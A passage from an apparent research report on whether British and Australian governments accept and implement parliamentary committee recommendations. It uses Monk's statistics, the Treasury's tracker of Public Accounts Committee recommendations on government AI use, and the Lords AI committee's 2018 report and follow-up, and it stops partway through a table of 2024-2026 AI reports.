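The best statistical evidence on cross-party agreement comes from Australia. In *A statistical analysis of government responses to committee reports*, Monk randomly sampled 76 reports from the 2001 to 2004 parliament, all of which asked the government to do something new. Monk counted a recommendation as accepted if the government agreed to it in full or in part or was still considering it. Monk treated agreement "in principle" as a rejection, because it usually meant that nothing new would happen. Monk also counted a recommendation as rejected if the government said it was already doing what was asked before the report came out, and acknowledged that this rule misses cases where the government acted early because it expected the recommendation.

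On this definition, the government accepted at least one recommendation from 48 of the 76 reports, or 63.2%. The average acceptance rate per report was 35.2%. It varied a great deal between types of committee:

| Type of committee | Party with the majority | Average acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Joint (both houses) | Government | 54.0% |
| Senate legislation | Government | 30.5% |
| House of Representatives | Government | 22.4% |
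| Senate references and select | Opposition | 13.6% |

Monk measured agreement by the share of a committee's members who backed the majority report without adding comments of their own, which averaged about 84%. Monk then used a regression to estimate the chance that the government would accept at least one recommendation. For a joint committee's report with four recommendations, average press coverage and 83% agreement, the chance was 76%. Unanimity raised it by 17 percentage points, and agreement of only two-thirds lowered it by 33 points.

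To reach agreement, committee members have to drop recommendations that the other side won't sign, which can reduce the number the government accepts. In Monk's example, a joint committee of 20 has drafted nine recommendations, and its eight opposition members object to some of them. If the majority publishes all nine over their dissent, the government can be expected to accept 4.78. If dropping one recommendation wins everyone's support, the expected number rises to 5.03. If the majority has to drop two, the number falls to 4.37, and it would do better to publish all nine.

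The example treats every recommendation as equally important, as Monk noted. On an AI committee, the recommendation that divides the parties could easily be the one for a new law or regulator. Dropping it might raise the number of accepted recommendations but remove the most valuable one from the report.

Unanimous reports also achieve little if the subject is too safe. The ten House of Representatives reports in the sample drew only one dissent, from a single member, yet the government accepted just 22.4% of their recommendations. House committees also received the most replies saying that the government was already taking the recommended action. These committees depended for most of their subjects on referrals from ministers or the House, where the government had a majority, and Monk suspected that they were holding low-risk inquiries. Joint committees were far more successful, although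 they had slightly more dissent.

The low rate for Senate references committees does not necessarily contradict Russell and Benton's finding on opposition chairs. In the House of Commons, an opposition chair led a committee on which the governing party had most of the members, so a report needed support from both sides. On a Senate references committee, the opposition could write the report alone. Australian oppositions often used these committees to challenge the government, and may not have been trying to get recommendations accepted.

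Monk also found that acceptance varied with the kind of inquiry. Compared with inquiries into policy, the acceptance rate was 22 percentage points higher for inquiries into administration and 29 points higher for inquiries into bills, among the 48 reports with at least one accepted recommendation. Governments tended to take a committee's advice on a bill either substantially or not at all, and they accepted nothing from more than 60% of the Senate legislation committees' reports, most of which dealt with bills. This suggests that a committee examining an existing AI bill may have more chance of shaping the law than one asking for a bill, but it also risks being ignored entirely.

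Inquiries that made eight recommendations instead of four were 14 percentage points more likely to have the government accept at least one, which Monk compared to buying more lottery tickets. But among House inquiries and inquiries into administration that had at least one recommendation accepted, longer lists had lower acceptance rates, perhaps because committees add their weaker ideas last. Monk thought a dozen was a sensible limit for most reports. Bob Charles, a former chair of the public accounts committee, had similarly warned that the important recommendations in a list of 50 "tend to get lost in the flood".

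### Press attention

Monk's result on newspaper coverage contradicts Russell and Benton's. Monk searched five Australian newspapers for mentions of each report in the two days after its publication. A report scored one point for each paper that mentioned it, plus a larger bonus for articles closer to the front page, with a maximum total of 10. Most reports got little attention. The average score was 1.39, roughly equivalent to one article on page three of one newspaper.

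Raising the score from 1.33 to 5 made the government 20 percentage points more likely to accept at least one recommendation. A score of 5 is roughly equivalent to page-four coverage in four of the five papers. Among reports that had at least one recommendation accepted, the same increase raised the acceptance rate by 21.5 percentage points. Both effects were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them.

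Press coverage appears to help recommendations succeed only after the regression controls for committee type and the other characteristics. In the simple averages, the reports that the government rejected or ignored got slightly more coverage. The 48 reports with an accepted recommendation had an average press score of 1.24, which puts the other 28 at about 1.65. The rejected or ignored reports got more because newspapers paid most attention to Senate references committees, which the opposition controlled and whose recommendations the government usually turned down. These committees produced seven of the eight reports that scored above 5.

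An estimate that depends so heavily on these adjustments needs a large sample, and Monk had only 76 reports. Monk also began with 15 candidate variables, including squared versions of some, and dropped the weakest one at a time. This common method tends to make the remaining variables look more reliable than they are. In the published version of *A statistical analysis of government responses to committee reports*, the share of reports with an accepted recommendation also changed from 63.2% to 60.0%, though press coverage was still among the most important factors.

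Even if the association is real, the headlines may not have caused the acceptances. Newspapers cover subjects that already worry ministers, and worried ministers are more likely to accept advice. Monk quoted the political scientist John Uhr making a similar point, that a committee with a lot of publicity probably has the government's attention already. In addition, the outcome Monk studied here was what the government promised, and a minister facing bad headlines may promise more than the department later does.

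Russell and Benton used a much larger sample and followed recommendations through to implementation, so their finding that press coverage had no clear effect deserves more weight, at least for Britain. An AI committee has little reason to choose its subjects or wording to win headlines. Press coverage could still help when the government is close to accepting a committee's report, and the Institute for Government treated communications as one of six sources of influence.

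Monk later extended the work to what governments did after replying, in *Committee Inquiries in the Australian Parliament and their Influence on Government*. On average, the government accepted three recommendations per report and implemented two and a half of them. That is roughly five in six, almost the same proportion as in Russell and Benton's British sample. The most important characteristic of a report was how far it affected the government's reputation, followed by the breadth of its political support. Newspaper coverage may have been partly a proxy for reputation in the earlier paper, since the three reports with the highest press scores were all inquiries into the conduct of ministers.

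## Official trackers of accepted recommendations

Monk, like Russell and Benton, had to find out independently whether governments had kept their promises. In Britain, the Treasury regularly collects and publishes updates from departments on the recommendations they accepted from the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee (PAC), which examines how departments spend public money. The completion rates are high, but departments write their own entries. The record now covers 13 recommendations about AI, because the PAC reported on the government's use of AI in 2025.

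### Why the Public Accounts Committee is different

The Public Accounts Committee (PAC) dates from William Gladstone's time as chancellor in the nineteenth century and is the oldest committee of its kind in the Commons. The House appoints it to examine the accounts of the money that Parliament grants, according to the standing orders quoted at the front of the committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025). Its inquiries usually start from a report by the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, so members begin with evidence that auditors have gathered.

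At most select committees, officials speak on the minister's behalf. The main witness at the Public Accounts Committee (PAC) is usually the department's accounting officer, who is personally responsible for how the department spends public money. Accounting officers, normally the permanent secretary (the department's most senior civil servant), therefore have to defend their own management, and may have to return if the committee is unhappy with what follows. The Treasury shares the committee's interest in value for money, so a department that ignores the PAC also risks annoying the ministry that sets its budget.

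The PAC's acceptance rate of nearly 90%, compared with 40% for other committees, probably reflects both its greater standing and what it asks for. Because it examines spending, it mostly recommends better management, clearer figures and firmer plans, which are easier for the government to accept than calls for new laws.

The progress reports began with a Commons motion that Margaret Hodge, then chair of the PAC, put forward in December 2010. It called on the government to implement every PAC recommendation it had accepted and asked ministers to make a statement to the House about any still not implemented a year after acceptance. The first progress report followed in January 2012. According to HM Treasury's *Treasury minutes progress report* page, the Treasury asks departments for updates twice a year, and the committee will recall accounting officers if it is not satisfied with their department's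 performance.

The Treasury has not kept strictly to that timetable. It published reports in May 2024, March 2025, December 2025 and June 2026, at intervals of six to ten months. The reports cover only recommendations that the government accepted, so they do not track rejected ones after the government's first reply.

The reports can keep a failure to carry out an accepted recommendation visible for years, without a member of Parliament having to remember to ask about it. In 2018 the PAC recommended that the Ministry of Defence cut the share of military family homes standing empty to at most 10% within three years. The ministry agreed and set a target date of March 2022. HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes Progress Report* (2025) shows that 8,926 of 47,045 homes, about 19%, were empty in September 2025, and gives a new target date of November 2026.

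### What departments reported about 2010 to 2012

In the main study of the tracker, *Does government implement recommendations from the Public Accounts Committee?*, public administration researchers Elston and Zhang followed 524 actions that the government had accepted from the PAC's reports of 2010 to 2012. They used the first 14 progress reports, up to November 2020. Departments said they had implemented 93.7% of the actions and withdrew their acceptance of 2.7%. New reports or policies superseded 1.5%, and departments gave no update on another 1.5%. One action, on debt collection by the Department for Education, was still in progress.

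The PAC's 93.7% is higher than the 84% that Russell and Benton found for accepted recommendations, but it is self-reported and measured over eight or more years. The two figures therefore cannot show whether departments keep promises to the PAC more often than promises to other committees.

The reports contain much less information about speed. Elston and Zhang found both a target date and a completion date for only 110 of the 524 actions. Departments completed about a third of these within six months before or after the first target date, and about two-thirds (roughly 73 actions, or 14% of the total) within twelve months. The actions without both dates may have been just as prompt, but the reports don't show whether they were. Members of Parliament therefore could not reliably use the reports to identify actions still unfinished after a year, which the 2010 motion had wanted ministers to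 explain.

Departments can also improve their record by moving their target dates. Measured against the final date instead of the first, another 11 of the 110 actions finished within six months of the target, and none finished more than 24 months late. Some revisions are justified because a project can turn out to be harder than expected, but a reader who sees only the latest date will miss the delay.

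Elston and Zhang lacked the resources to compare what the committee had asked for with what departments delivered. But they found signs that some departments had exaggerated their compliance, and they describe two cases.

In November 2011 the PAC asked the Department of Health to clarify its rules on personal budgets, the sums that some social care users can spend on their own support, and to develop a complaints process. The department agreed, then revised its timetable three times, finally to April 2016. When it certified the action as complete, it had replaced the promised appeal system with a promise of future work on appeals by April 2020.

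In the other case, early in 2012, the PAC asked the government to release the information it used to judge local authorities' plans for managing flood risk. The request was fairly simple, but the environment department set a vague target, promising to evaluate the plans within three years. It then closed the action early without evaluating them, and pointed to material that was already public.

Two cases out of 524 are too few to show how common exaggeration is, but the differences between types of action suggest that it is more than an occasional lapse. Departments reported the fastest and fullest completion for changes to their own management, for guidance and for control of the public bodies they oversee. Actions involving research, analysis and data were the slowest and least fully completed. Elston and Zhang attribute this partly to the long lead time of research, but they also found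 that departments tended to report such actions as complete before the results were known. This matters for AI because committees often ask for reviews, pilots and evaluations.

Elston and Zhang's journal article, *Implementing Public Accounts Committee Recommendations* (2023), concludes that the reports give rich detail on many recommendations but little on the overall timeliness and quality of implementation. They wanted fixed publication dates, precise completion dates and limits on revising targets. They also wanted Treasury rules on when an accounting officer may call an action implemented, and a requirement that departments say which parts of a recommendation they have dropped.

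### The inquiry into the government's use of AI

The PAC's AI inquiry followed the usual pattern. In March 2024 the National Audit Office reported on AI in government, finding that 70% of the public bodies it surveyed were piloting AI or planning to use it. The committee took evidence on 30 January 2025 from the Cabinet Office and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which leads on digital government, and published its report on 26 March 2025.

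The committee focused on how well government buys and uses AI rather than on the risks of frontier AI. It thought that old computer systems ("legacy technology") and poor data were holding back AI in public services, and that slow progress on transparency was putting public trust at risk. The government agreed to all of the committee's 13 recommendations in HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2025), published in June. The table tracks each one to its last reported status, using the Treasury's numbering.

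| No. | What the committee asked for | What the government said when it agreed | First target | Latest target | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Say publicly how it will fund work on the riskiest legacy technology | It would rank departments' funding bids | Winter 2025 | None | Implemented, October 2025 |
| 1b | Measure the cost of fixing legacy technology and of leaving it | It would define common measures | January 2026 | Autumn 2026 | Postponed twice |
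| 1c | Track the money for this work and act on slow progress | It would design a tracking method with the Treasury | January 2026 | Autumn 2026 | Postponed twice |
| 1d | Tackle poor data and barriers to sharing it | The details would be in a digital roadmap | October 2025 | None | Implemented, December 2025 |
| 2a | Report on departments' compliance with a transparency standard for algorithms | It would publish records for all tools identified so far | January 2026 | January 2026 | In progress, December 2025 |
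| 2b | Explain how spending controls will make high-risk AI safe and ethical | It would give an update in the autumn | October 2025 | None | Implemented, October 2025 |
| 3 | Explain how and when reforms will close the digital skills gap | It was already reforming pay, training and leadership | March 2026 | None | Complete, May 2026; committee followed up |
| 4a | Collect and share lessons from AI pilots | It was setting up teams to do so | May 2026 | May 2026 | In progress, December 2025 |
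| 4b | Say how it will find AI products that many departments could use | It was developing a proposal | May 2026 | May 2026 | In progress, December 2025 |
| 5 | Say publicly how its framework for buying AI will treat suppliers and get value | It would publish a framework | January 2026 | September 2026 | Postponed |
| 6a | Back the roadmap with a clear implementation plan | It would set up senior oversight and measures of progress | October 2025 | None | Implemented, December 2025 |
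| 6b | Consider making public bodies report yearly on digital and AI progress | It would write guidance | June 2026 | December 2026 | Postponed |
| 6c | Consider placing a senior digital officer in each department | It was exploring ways to do so | June 2026 | December 2026 | Postponed |

The government fully accepted the PAC's first six recommendations, 1a to 2b, but set later deadlines than the PAC wanted. The PAC had asked DSIT to answer them within six months, by late September 2025. The government's earliest initial target was October 2025, and three were in January 2026. A count of replies would not show this difference.

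DSIT first postponed work in a letter of 18 November 2025 from Emran Mian, its permanent secretary. PublicTechnology's *GDS and Treasury monitor departments to prevent diversion of funding* (2025) quotes the reasons. The work on costs (1b) would slip from January to June 2026 because of its scale and complexity. The work on tracking money (1c) would slip to May because the department wanted to combine it with a wider effort with the Treasury to stop departments spending money meant for legacy systems and cyber security on other things. PublicTechnology presented the delay to 1c as the result of a more ambitious scheme. That is plausible, since a system that can stop money being diverted is more useful than one that only records where it went.

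Six months later DSIT moved both dates again. In a letter of 18 May 2026, as summarised in Beyond The Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), Mian put 1b and 1c back to autumn 2026. The stated reason for 1b was "the time required to put sufficient resource in place", which differs from the reason given in November. Mian also moved the procurement framework (5) to September 2026 and the two recommendations on digital leadership (6b and 6c) to December 2026. Beyond The Vote, a website that summarises parliamentary documents, described the letter as pushing back most of the deadlines. This is true of the six recommendations that Mian discussed, five of which had new dates, but not of the original 13.

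By DSIT's own account, it had completed five of the 13 recommendations within 14 months of the report and postponed another five. This is not unusually slow. If DSIT keeps to its latest dates, it will finish every postponed recommendation within twelve months of its first target date, as happened with two-thirds of the dated actions in Elston and Zhang's study.

### What counted as implemented

The completed entries deserve more attention than the delays, because some of them describe work that had not happened yet.

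Recommendations 1d and 6a both depended on the government's digital roadmap, a plan for modernising public services up to 2030. The Treasury's December 2025 progress report listed both as implemented that month. Yet according to the entry for 1d, on data-sharing, DSIT "will set out details" of its work in the "upcoming" roadmap. The government did not publish the roadmap until 19 January 2026, the date of the ministerial statement in UK Parliament's *A roadmap for modern digital government 2025-2030* (2026). DSIT claimed completion only a few weeks early, but a reader of the tracker in December would have believed that the government had already explained how it would deal with poor data, when it had only promised to do so.

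In recommendation 6a, the committee asked for clear lines of responsibility. The government promised in June 2025 that named senior officials in the Government Digital Service, part of DSIT, would drive the roadmap across departments. The December entry marks the recommendation as implemented but no longer mentions these officials. It refers more vaguely to senior oversight and describes some measures of progress as "being established".

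A similar omission affected 6c, which was still in progress. In June the government said it intended the digital chiefs of central departments to report partly to the Government Chief Digital Officer. This was the closest part of its reply to the committee's idea of placing a central digital officer in each department. The December entry repeats most of the June text but leaves out this plan. The government may have pursued it elsewhere, but a reader would have to compare the two documents line by line to notice the omission. If departments had been required to list what they dropped, both omissions would have been visible.

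DSIT judged recommendation 4a, on sharing the lessons of AI pilots, more strictly than 1d. By December it had published guides and case studies on a public website but still listed 4a as in progress. It had published less for 1d, which it called finished. The inconsistency is more likely due to the lack of a common standard for completion than to deliberate exaggeration.

Recommendation 2b comes closest to AI safety. It called for an explanation of how tighter spending controls on high-risk uses of AI would support "safe and ethical" use. The Treasury marked it implemented in October 2025. According to the entry, officials ask departments targeted questions about high-risk AI projects when they seek approval for digital spending, and refer some to AI specialists. The Ministry of Defence and the Home Office were already using a new framework for managing AI risks, although the government had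 yet to publish it. Neither the recommendation nor the entry covers whether the controls had stopped or changed a risky project, so the "implemented" status is little evidence of safety, even if it is accurate.

Outsiders can check 2a more easily. The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments to publish a record of the algorithmic tools they use. By December 2025 they had published more than 90, and DSIT said it was on schedule to finish the records for all tools identified by the previous March before the year ended. Anyone can count the published records, but the entry doesn't give the number of tools that need one, so the published records could cover nearly all of them or a small fraction. The end-of-year target also left out arm's-length bodies, the public agencies that operate at some distance from ministers.

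In recommendation 1a, the committee wanted DSIT to say publicly how it would fund work on the riskiest old systems. The entry describes how DSIT and the Treasury assessed departments' bids but mentions no public explanation. In May 2026 the department told the PAC, in connection with a different report, that it could not produce a ranked list of legacy systems across government from its 2024 data. Beyond The Vote's *Letter from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026) gives reasons including incomplete coverage and a lack of updates. The two statements are compatible, because ranking funding bids is a narrower task than ranking every system. But the government could direct money to the highest risks only among the systems that departments had put forward.

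### When the committee checks

The PAC sometimes questions a department's claim that it has carried out a recommendation. On 11 May 2026 DSIT sent the committee an update on digital skills and declared recommendation 3 complete. The committee's chair, Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, wrote back in June to ask about its progress. Mian (2026) replied on 14 July with more detail on measures and oversight. The aim was to increase digital, data and cyber specialists from about 5% of the civil service to 10% by 2030. Mian admitted that the government had no clear forecasts of its demand for AI skills and that its workforce strategy was still to come.

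The committee had asked how the reforms would close the skills gap and by when. A department that cannot forecast how many AI specialists it needs can't fully explain how it will close the gap. The July letter answered more of the question than an entry marked "implemented" would have, and the committee got it only by asking again.

The committee has challenged other entries in the same way. In May 2026 the Cabinet Office and DSIT marked as closed six recommendations from a report on the government's dealings with digital suppliers (Beyond The Vote, *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Cabinet Office*, 2026). On 4 June the committee wrote that several closed recommendations from that report had not been fully implemented (Beyond The Vote, *Letter to the Permanent Secretary at the Cabinet Office*, 2026).

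A department can also close a recommendation without knowing whether anybody has followed it. The PAC asked for the appointment letters of the most senior officials in every department to include digital responsibilities. DSIT arranged for departments to acknowledge digital risks in certain letters, and closed the recommendation. But Mian told the committee, in a letter quoted by PublicTechnology, that DSIT had left the matter "to the discretion of departments" and did not monitor whether they complied.

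These checks depend on members and their staff noticing a weak entry and finding time to pursue it. The December 2025 progress report is more than 260 pages long and covers reports from seven parliamentary sessions.

### How much credit the inquiry deserves

Even accurate entries would not show what DSIT would have done without the inquiry. The government had published its plan for digital government, *A blueprint for modern digital government*, in January 2025, two months before the PAC's report. Several recommendations asked it to carry out that plan well. Recommendation 6a concerned a roadmap the government had already proposed, recommendation 5 concerned a procurement framework it was already planning, and part of 6b concerned its existing commitment to put digital leaders on boards. The government's replies often begin with work already under way. On transparency, for instance, it said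 it was "continuing to implement" a standard that was already mandatory.

Monk's rule would count many of these as "already doing" replies and therefore as rejections, while the Treasury's tracker counts them all as agreed. The PAC's most plausible contribution was pressure to finish, which neither classification captures. The committee made DSIT attach dates to its plans, explain each delay in writing and, on skills, give a fuller account than it had first offered. These effects were modest, and the National Audit Office deserves part of the credit because its report came a year before the committee's.

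Recommendation 1c, on tracking money for legacy systems, is the clearest candidate for something new. The government's first reply promised only a method of tracking the money. By November 2025, DSIT and the Treasury had protected it for key projects and were working on ways to stop departments diverting it. But they did this as part of the spending review, where the Treasury has its own reasons to prevent diversion, so the committee may have reinforced the decision without causing it.

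### Trackers that auditors check

Other countries give more of the checking to people outside the department. The Australian National Audit Office has audited whether agencies carried out the parliamentary committee recommendations they had agreed to. Auditors ask for evidence when an agency says it has carried out a recommendation, so the agency has to do more than describe its plans. These audits cover selected agencies at a particular time, whereas the British progress reports cover every department that has accepted a PAC recommendation. An audit office can also miss a reversal, as Australia's did when the Australian Treasury quietly dropped a recommendation that had been accepted.

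The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) continuously checks whether agencies have acted on its recommendations, including those on AI. It publishes the status of each recommendation and distinguishes those that agencies implemented from those it closed without implementation. GAO's own staff decide whether an agency's evidence justifies closing a recommendation, so an agency cannot shorten the list of thousands still open by declaring its work complete. GAO's record mainly measures the influence of auditors, because the recommendations are its own rather than those of a congressional committee.

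Under a rule like GAO's, the two British recommendations that depended on the roadmap would probably have stayed open until at least January 2026, when there was a document to check. The entry on funding for legacy technology might also have stayed open until DSIT could show an auditor where it had published its approach.

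## The House of Lords follow-up on its 2018 AI report

The Treasury's tracker covers only one committee. Other committees have to check for themselves whether the government kept its promises, and a temporary committee cannot, because it ceases to exist once it has reported. The House of Lords had this problem with its Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, appointed in June 2017 for a single inquiry. In 2020 the Lords used a new procedure to follow up on that committee's recommendations, so there are now two reports and two government replies on many of the same requests.

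### Two reports and two replies

The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones chaired the 13-member House of Lords AI committee. Its report, *AI in the UK*, came out on 16 April 2018 and dealt mostly with data, skills, investment and ethics. The committee discussed the prospect of machines far more intelligent than people, but judged the real risks of AI to be "far more mundane".

The government replied on 28 June, slightly later than its two-month aim. The UK Government's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee’s Report* (2018) goes through 74 numbered paragraphs. It calls them all recommendations, but many only state a view, so an acceptance rate out of 74 would mean little. Number 22, for instance, is an observation that Britain does excellent AI research but struggles to turn it into products.

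Ministers rejected few recommendations outright. They refused to reserve part of a £2.5 billion investment fund for AI companies, because the fund was open to every sector. They gave a partial answer or none to nine recommendations, because these concerned the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an advisory body the government was still setting up.

The Lords Liaison Committee, which oversees the House's other committees, used to follow up past inquiries by letter. In July 2019 it proposed holding evidence sessions as well, and the AI report was the first to be followed up this way. According to the dates in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Committee*, the Liaison Committee's chair wrote to the science minister in February 2020 and waited more than six months for an answer. The committee then questioned nine witnesses on the morning of 14 October and published *No Room for Complacency*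 on 18 December. The UK Government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) followed on 22 February 2021.

The table follows seven subjects through these documents and on to 2026.

| Subject | Request, 2018 | First reply, 2018 | Follow-up, 2020 | Second reply, 2021 | Position by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | One national framework, with a clear lead in Cabinet | Described the new AI bodies, but named no Cabinet lead | Wanted a Cabinet committee and a five-year strategy | Kept responsibility split between departments; was considering a strategy | Strategy published in 2021; AI minister attends Cabinet |
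| Ethics | An urgent AI code for all sectors | Left to the new Centre | Found many private codes but no national one | Pointed to guidance for the public sector | Five non-binding principles, published in 2023 |
| Public understanding | Industry schemes to tell consumers when AI makes important decisions | Would raise it with the AI Council; businesses to decide for now | Wanted government to explain actively how it uses data | Cited its data strategy and plans for media literacy | Public records of central government's own tools |
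| Skills | Industry to match public money for retraining; short AI conversion courses | Retraining scheme already in development | Wanted training for work alongside AI | Listed general skills programmes and 2,500 conversion courses | Retraining scheme absorbed into other programmes |
| Regulation | No blanket AI law; look for gaps | Agreed | Still no cross-cutting law; train regulators by July 2021 | A working group would consider training | No cross-sector AI law |
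| Autonomous weapons | Align the British definition with other countries' within eight months | No plans to change it | Still not aligned | Had accepted NATO's terms for autonomous systems | NATO terms in use, but no agreed definition of the weapons |
| Global summit | Hold one in London by the end of 2019 | Did not answer the point | Did not repeat the request | Did not raise it | AI Safety Summit held in November 2023 |

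### What the government had already announced

The 2018 reply largely listed work under way. The government had announced the National Retraining Scheme in its Autumn Budget of 2017, and had already promised the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the Office for AI and the AI Council, a panel of outside experts. *Government's response to the Lords Select Committee AI report* (Wired-Gov, 2018) called the reply broadly supportive and noted that ministers had used it to highlight steps they had already taken. The committee itself had described its recommendations as a way to strengthen and extend the government's existing work.

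The committee's report probably did not prompt the AI Sector Deal, a package worth up to £0.95 billion with industry and universities, which the government launched ten days later. Ministers presented the deal as their response to the Hall-Pesenti review, an independent study of the AI industry that they had commissioned and published in 2017, and they could hardly have agreed a package of that size in ten days.

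The committee's influence on the conversion courses is harder to judge. It asked for courses of three to six months to help people from other subjects move into AI. By 2021 the government was funding 2,500 conversion courses, with 1,000 scholarships for people from underrepresented groups, but the courses followed the one-year master's model that the Hall-Pesenti review had suggested. Neither reply settles whether the committee had any effect. It may have helped to sustain support for the idea or added to the case for the scholarships, since it had also asked for more women and people from ethnic minorities on publicly funded PhDs.

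In 2018 the committee heard that the National Retraining Scheme would help adults whose jobs were most exposed to automation. Ministers folded the scheme into the broader National Skills Fund in autumn 2020 and did not mention it when they wrote about jobs again in 2021.

### What the government did later

The government's clearest reversal was on its definition of autonomous weapons. In 2018 the Ministry of Defence counted a system as autonomous only if it was "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Few existing systems could meet that standard, and the committee thought it left Britain out of step in international talks. The ministry at first refused to change the definition, but by February 2021 it had replaced it with NATO's, which covers systems that decide and act to reach a goal within set limits.

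This looks like the late adoption that Hawes noticed in older British data. But the government credited NATO, and Britain would probably have adopted its allies' terms anyway. The change also met only part of the request. The NATO terms cover autonomous systems in general, and the ministry told the Lords that it still had no working definition of lethal autonomous weapons. In 2023 another Lords committee, on AI in weapons, asked for a definition, and ministers declined.

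In 2018 the committee asked for a global summit at which governments, companies and civil society would agree a common framework for ethical AI. The government hosted a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, four years later than the committee wanted, but it was about the safety of frontier AI, a kind of risk the committee had treated as remote. The week after the summit, a witness told UK Parliament that companies' next models would have 10 to 100 times as much investment behind them. ChatGPT and the models that followed it explain the summit far better than the committee's request, which even the Liaison Committee had dropped.

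The Liaison Committee called for a five-year AI strategy in December 2020, and less than three weeks later the AI Council published a roadmap calling for a national strategy. In its reply to the Lords, the government said it was considering the Council's recommendation, and it published a strategy in September 2021. Lord Clement-Jones later told the Lords that the government had refused a Cabinet committee but committed to a strategy (Parallel Parliament, 2022), though the written reply had promised neither. The Council has the better claim to credit for the strategy because ministers named its roadmap, although the Lords' report may have made the idea harder to drop.

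The committee's other request on coordination was to make clear who was responsible for AI "around the Cabinet table". That request was met in 2026, when the AI minister began attending Cabinet meetings, but after eight years and several changes of Prime Minister it is hard to attribute this to the 2018 report.

The committee's request for an ethics code led to something different. The committee wanted a single code for public bodies and companies, which it thought could later become the basis for law. In 2020 the Liaison Committee asked instead for two sets of national standards, one for developing AI and one for using it. Ministers replied that the Government Digital Service would explore a way to be more open about algorithms in the public sector. That work led to the transparency standard that the Public Accounts Committee was still following up on in 2025. The UK Government's white paper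 of March 2023, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, set out five principles for regulators to apply. The 2018 committee had also proposed five principles, but the government said it had built on those of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

### Agreement on regulation

On paper, the committee's greatest success was its advice on regulation. In 2018 it said that a blanket AI law would be inappropriate "at this stage" and that existing regulators should deal with AI in their own sectors. The government agreed, and in January 2026 a minister was still telling the Lords that the vast majority of AI should be regulated at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate* (2026). A researcher would count this advice as fully accepted and implemented for eight years.

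Yet the advice asked ministers to carry on as they were. On Russell and Benton's scale the size of change was none or small, and Aldons would have discarded the recommendation as "soft". The parts that needed new work did worse. The committee wanted the National Audit Office to advise on whether regulators had enough money. Ministers pointed to a £10 million fund for regulators' new ideas and did not promise to consult the auditors. In 2020 the Liaison Committee wanted the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, to prepare an AI training course for other regulators by July 2021. Ministers said a working group of 32 regulators and other bodies would look at training needs, which might lead to a course.

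Some members of the committee have since changed their minds. By 2022 Lord Clement-Jones was arguing that some rules had to apply across all sectors. In June 2026 Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative who had also sat on the committee, opened a debate on the case for a cross-sector AI bill (Parallel Parliament, 2026). By then the government's view was closer to the committee's 2018 position than either peer's was.

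### What the follow-up found

The follow-up was most effective at finding delays. *AI in the UK*, an article by the law firm CMS, summarises its findings. The government had agreed in 2017 to set up the AI Council but did not name its members until May 2019, and the Liaison Committee could not establish why. The government had also promised in 2017 to appoint a Chief Data Officer by 2020, but had not begun to recruit one. In its 2021 reply, the government instead named three senior digital leaders, none with that title.

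Government work on data trusts, in which an independent steward looks after data for the people or organisations that supply it, drifted. In 2018 the committee assumed that the government would set them up, and asked only that people whose data the trusts held should have a say in running them. The government's reply that year gave the impression that the matter was in hand, but by 2020 the Liaison Committee was asking for faster progress on the trusts themselves. Ministers described pilot projects and legal research, and in 2022 Lord Clement-Jones said that too little had happened since.

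The follow-up covered a short period, however, ending with a Lords debate in May 2022, fifteen months after the government's second reply. This was too early to record what happened to two bodies the committee had relied on to carry out many of its recommendations. The government wound up the AI Council in 2023 and renamed the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation the following year.

### A committee judging its own influence

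Lord Clement-Jones and four other former members of the committee that wrote the 2018 report joined the questioning for the follow-up. UK Parliament's *Decisions document* lists them as present for the evidence sessions only, so the final report formally belonged to the Liaison Committee. Staff from the original inquiry also helped, and Lord Clement-Jones thanked them in the 2022 debate. Former members know what they meant by each recommendation, which makes them good at spotting evasive replies, but they have much less reason to ask whether the government would have acted without their recommendations.

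The new evidence was limited. The morning's session covered 20 numbered questions. Two of the nine witnesses were ministers and a third was an official, all answering for their own policies. A fourth chaired the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, and a fifth, Dame Wendy Hall, had co-written the review that proposed the AI Council. CMS also said it was unclear what evidence supported the Liaison Committee's conclusion that cross-cutting rules could not yet deal with AI.

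Praise from ministers doesn't show that the committee changed government action. A month before the sessions, a government spokesperson told the Lords that the AI committee had been "very influential already in our thinking", according to Parallel Parliament's *Covid-19* (2020). She named no decision that the committee had changed, and ministers risk nothing by praising a committee in its own House.

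The follow-up also had nothing to compare the committee with, though advice that ministers commission themselves offers a rough comparison. The Sector Deal took up the Hall-Pesenti review within months. A peer noted in Parallel Parliament's *42 Lord Clement-Jones debates involving the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology* that in January 2025 the government accepted, at least in part, all 50 recommendations of its AI Opportunities Action Plan, written by the technology investor Matt Clifford. Ministers choose such advisers and set their questions, so a high acceptance rate is to be expected.

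A better test would separate the requests the Lords shared with the government's own advisers from those they made alone. Ministers delivered a version of both shared requests examined here, the national strategy and the conversion courses, within about three years. The Lords were largely alone in asking for matched industry funding for retraining, an ethics code from the Centre, a summit by 2019 and a panel to redefine autonomous weapons within eight months. The government did none of these in the form or by the date they asked. Six examples chosen because they are well documented cannot establish a rule, but they are consistent with the government mostly acting on advice it had already sought.

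## British government replies to AI reports, 2024 to 2026

In 2018 the Lords committee advised against a general AI law. Since late 2023 other committees have asked for much more, including legal powers over the companies that build frontier AI, and three successive governments have had to answer them. The table covers six of these reports, chosen by hand, and leaves out others such as the Public Accounts Committee's 2025 report on how departments use AI. Six reports are too few to give an acceptance rate, but enough to compare what ministers wrote with what they did next.

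| Report | Published | Main request | Reply | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lords, AI in weapon systems | December 2023 | Proceed cautiously and define autonomous weapons | February 2024: described work under way; declined to adopt a definition | Still no agreed definition |
| Lords, large language models | February 2024 | Mandatory safety tests for high-risk models; action on copyright | April 2024: defended its "pro-innovation" approach | No mandatory tests |
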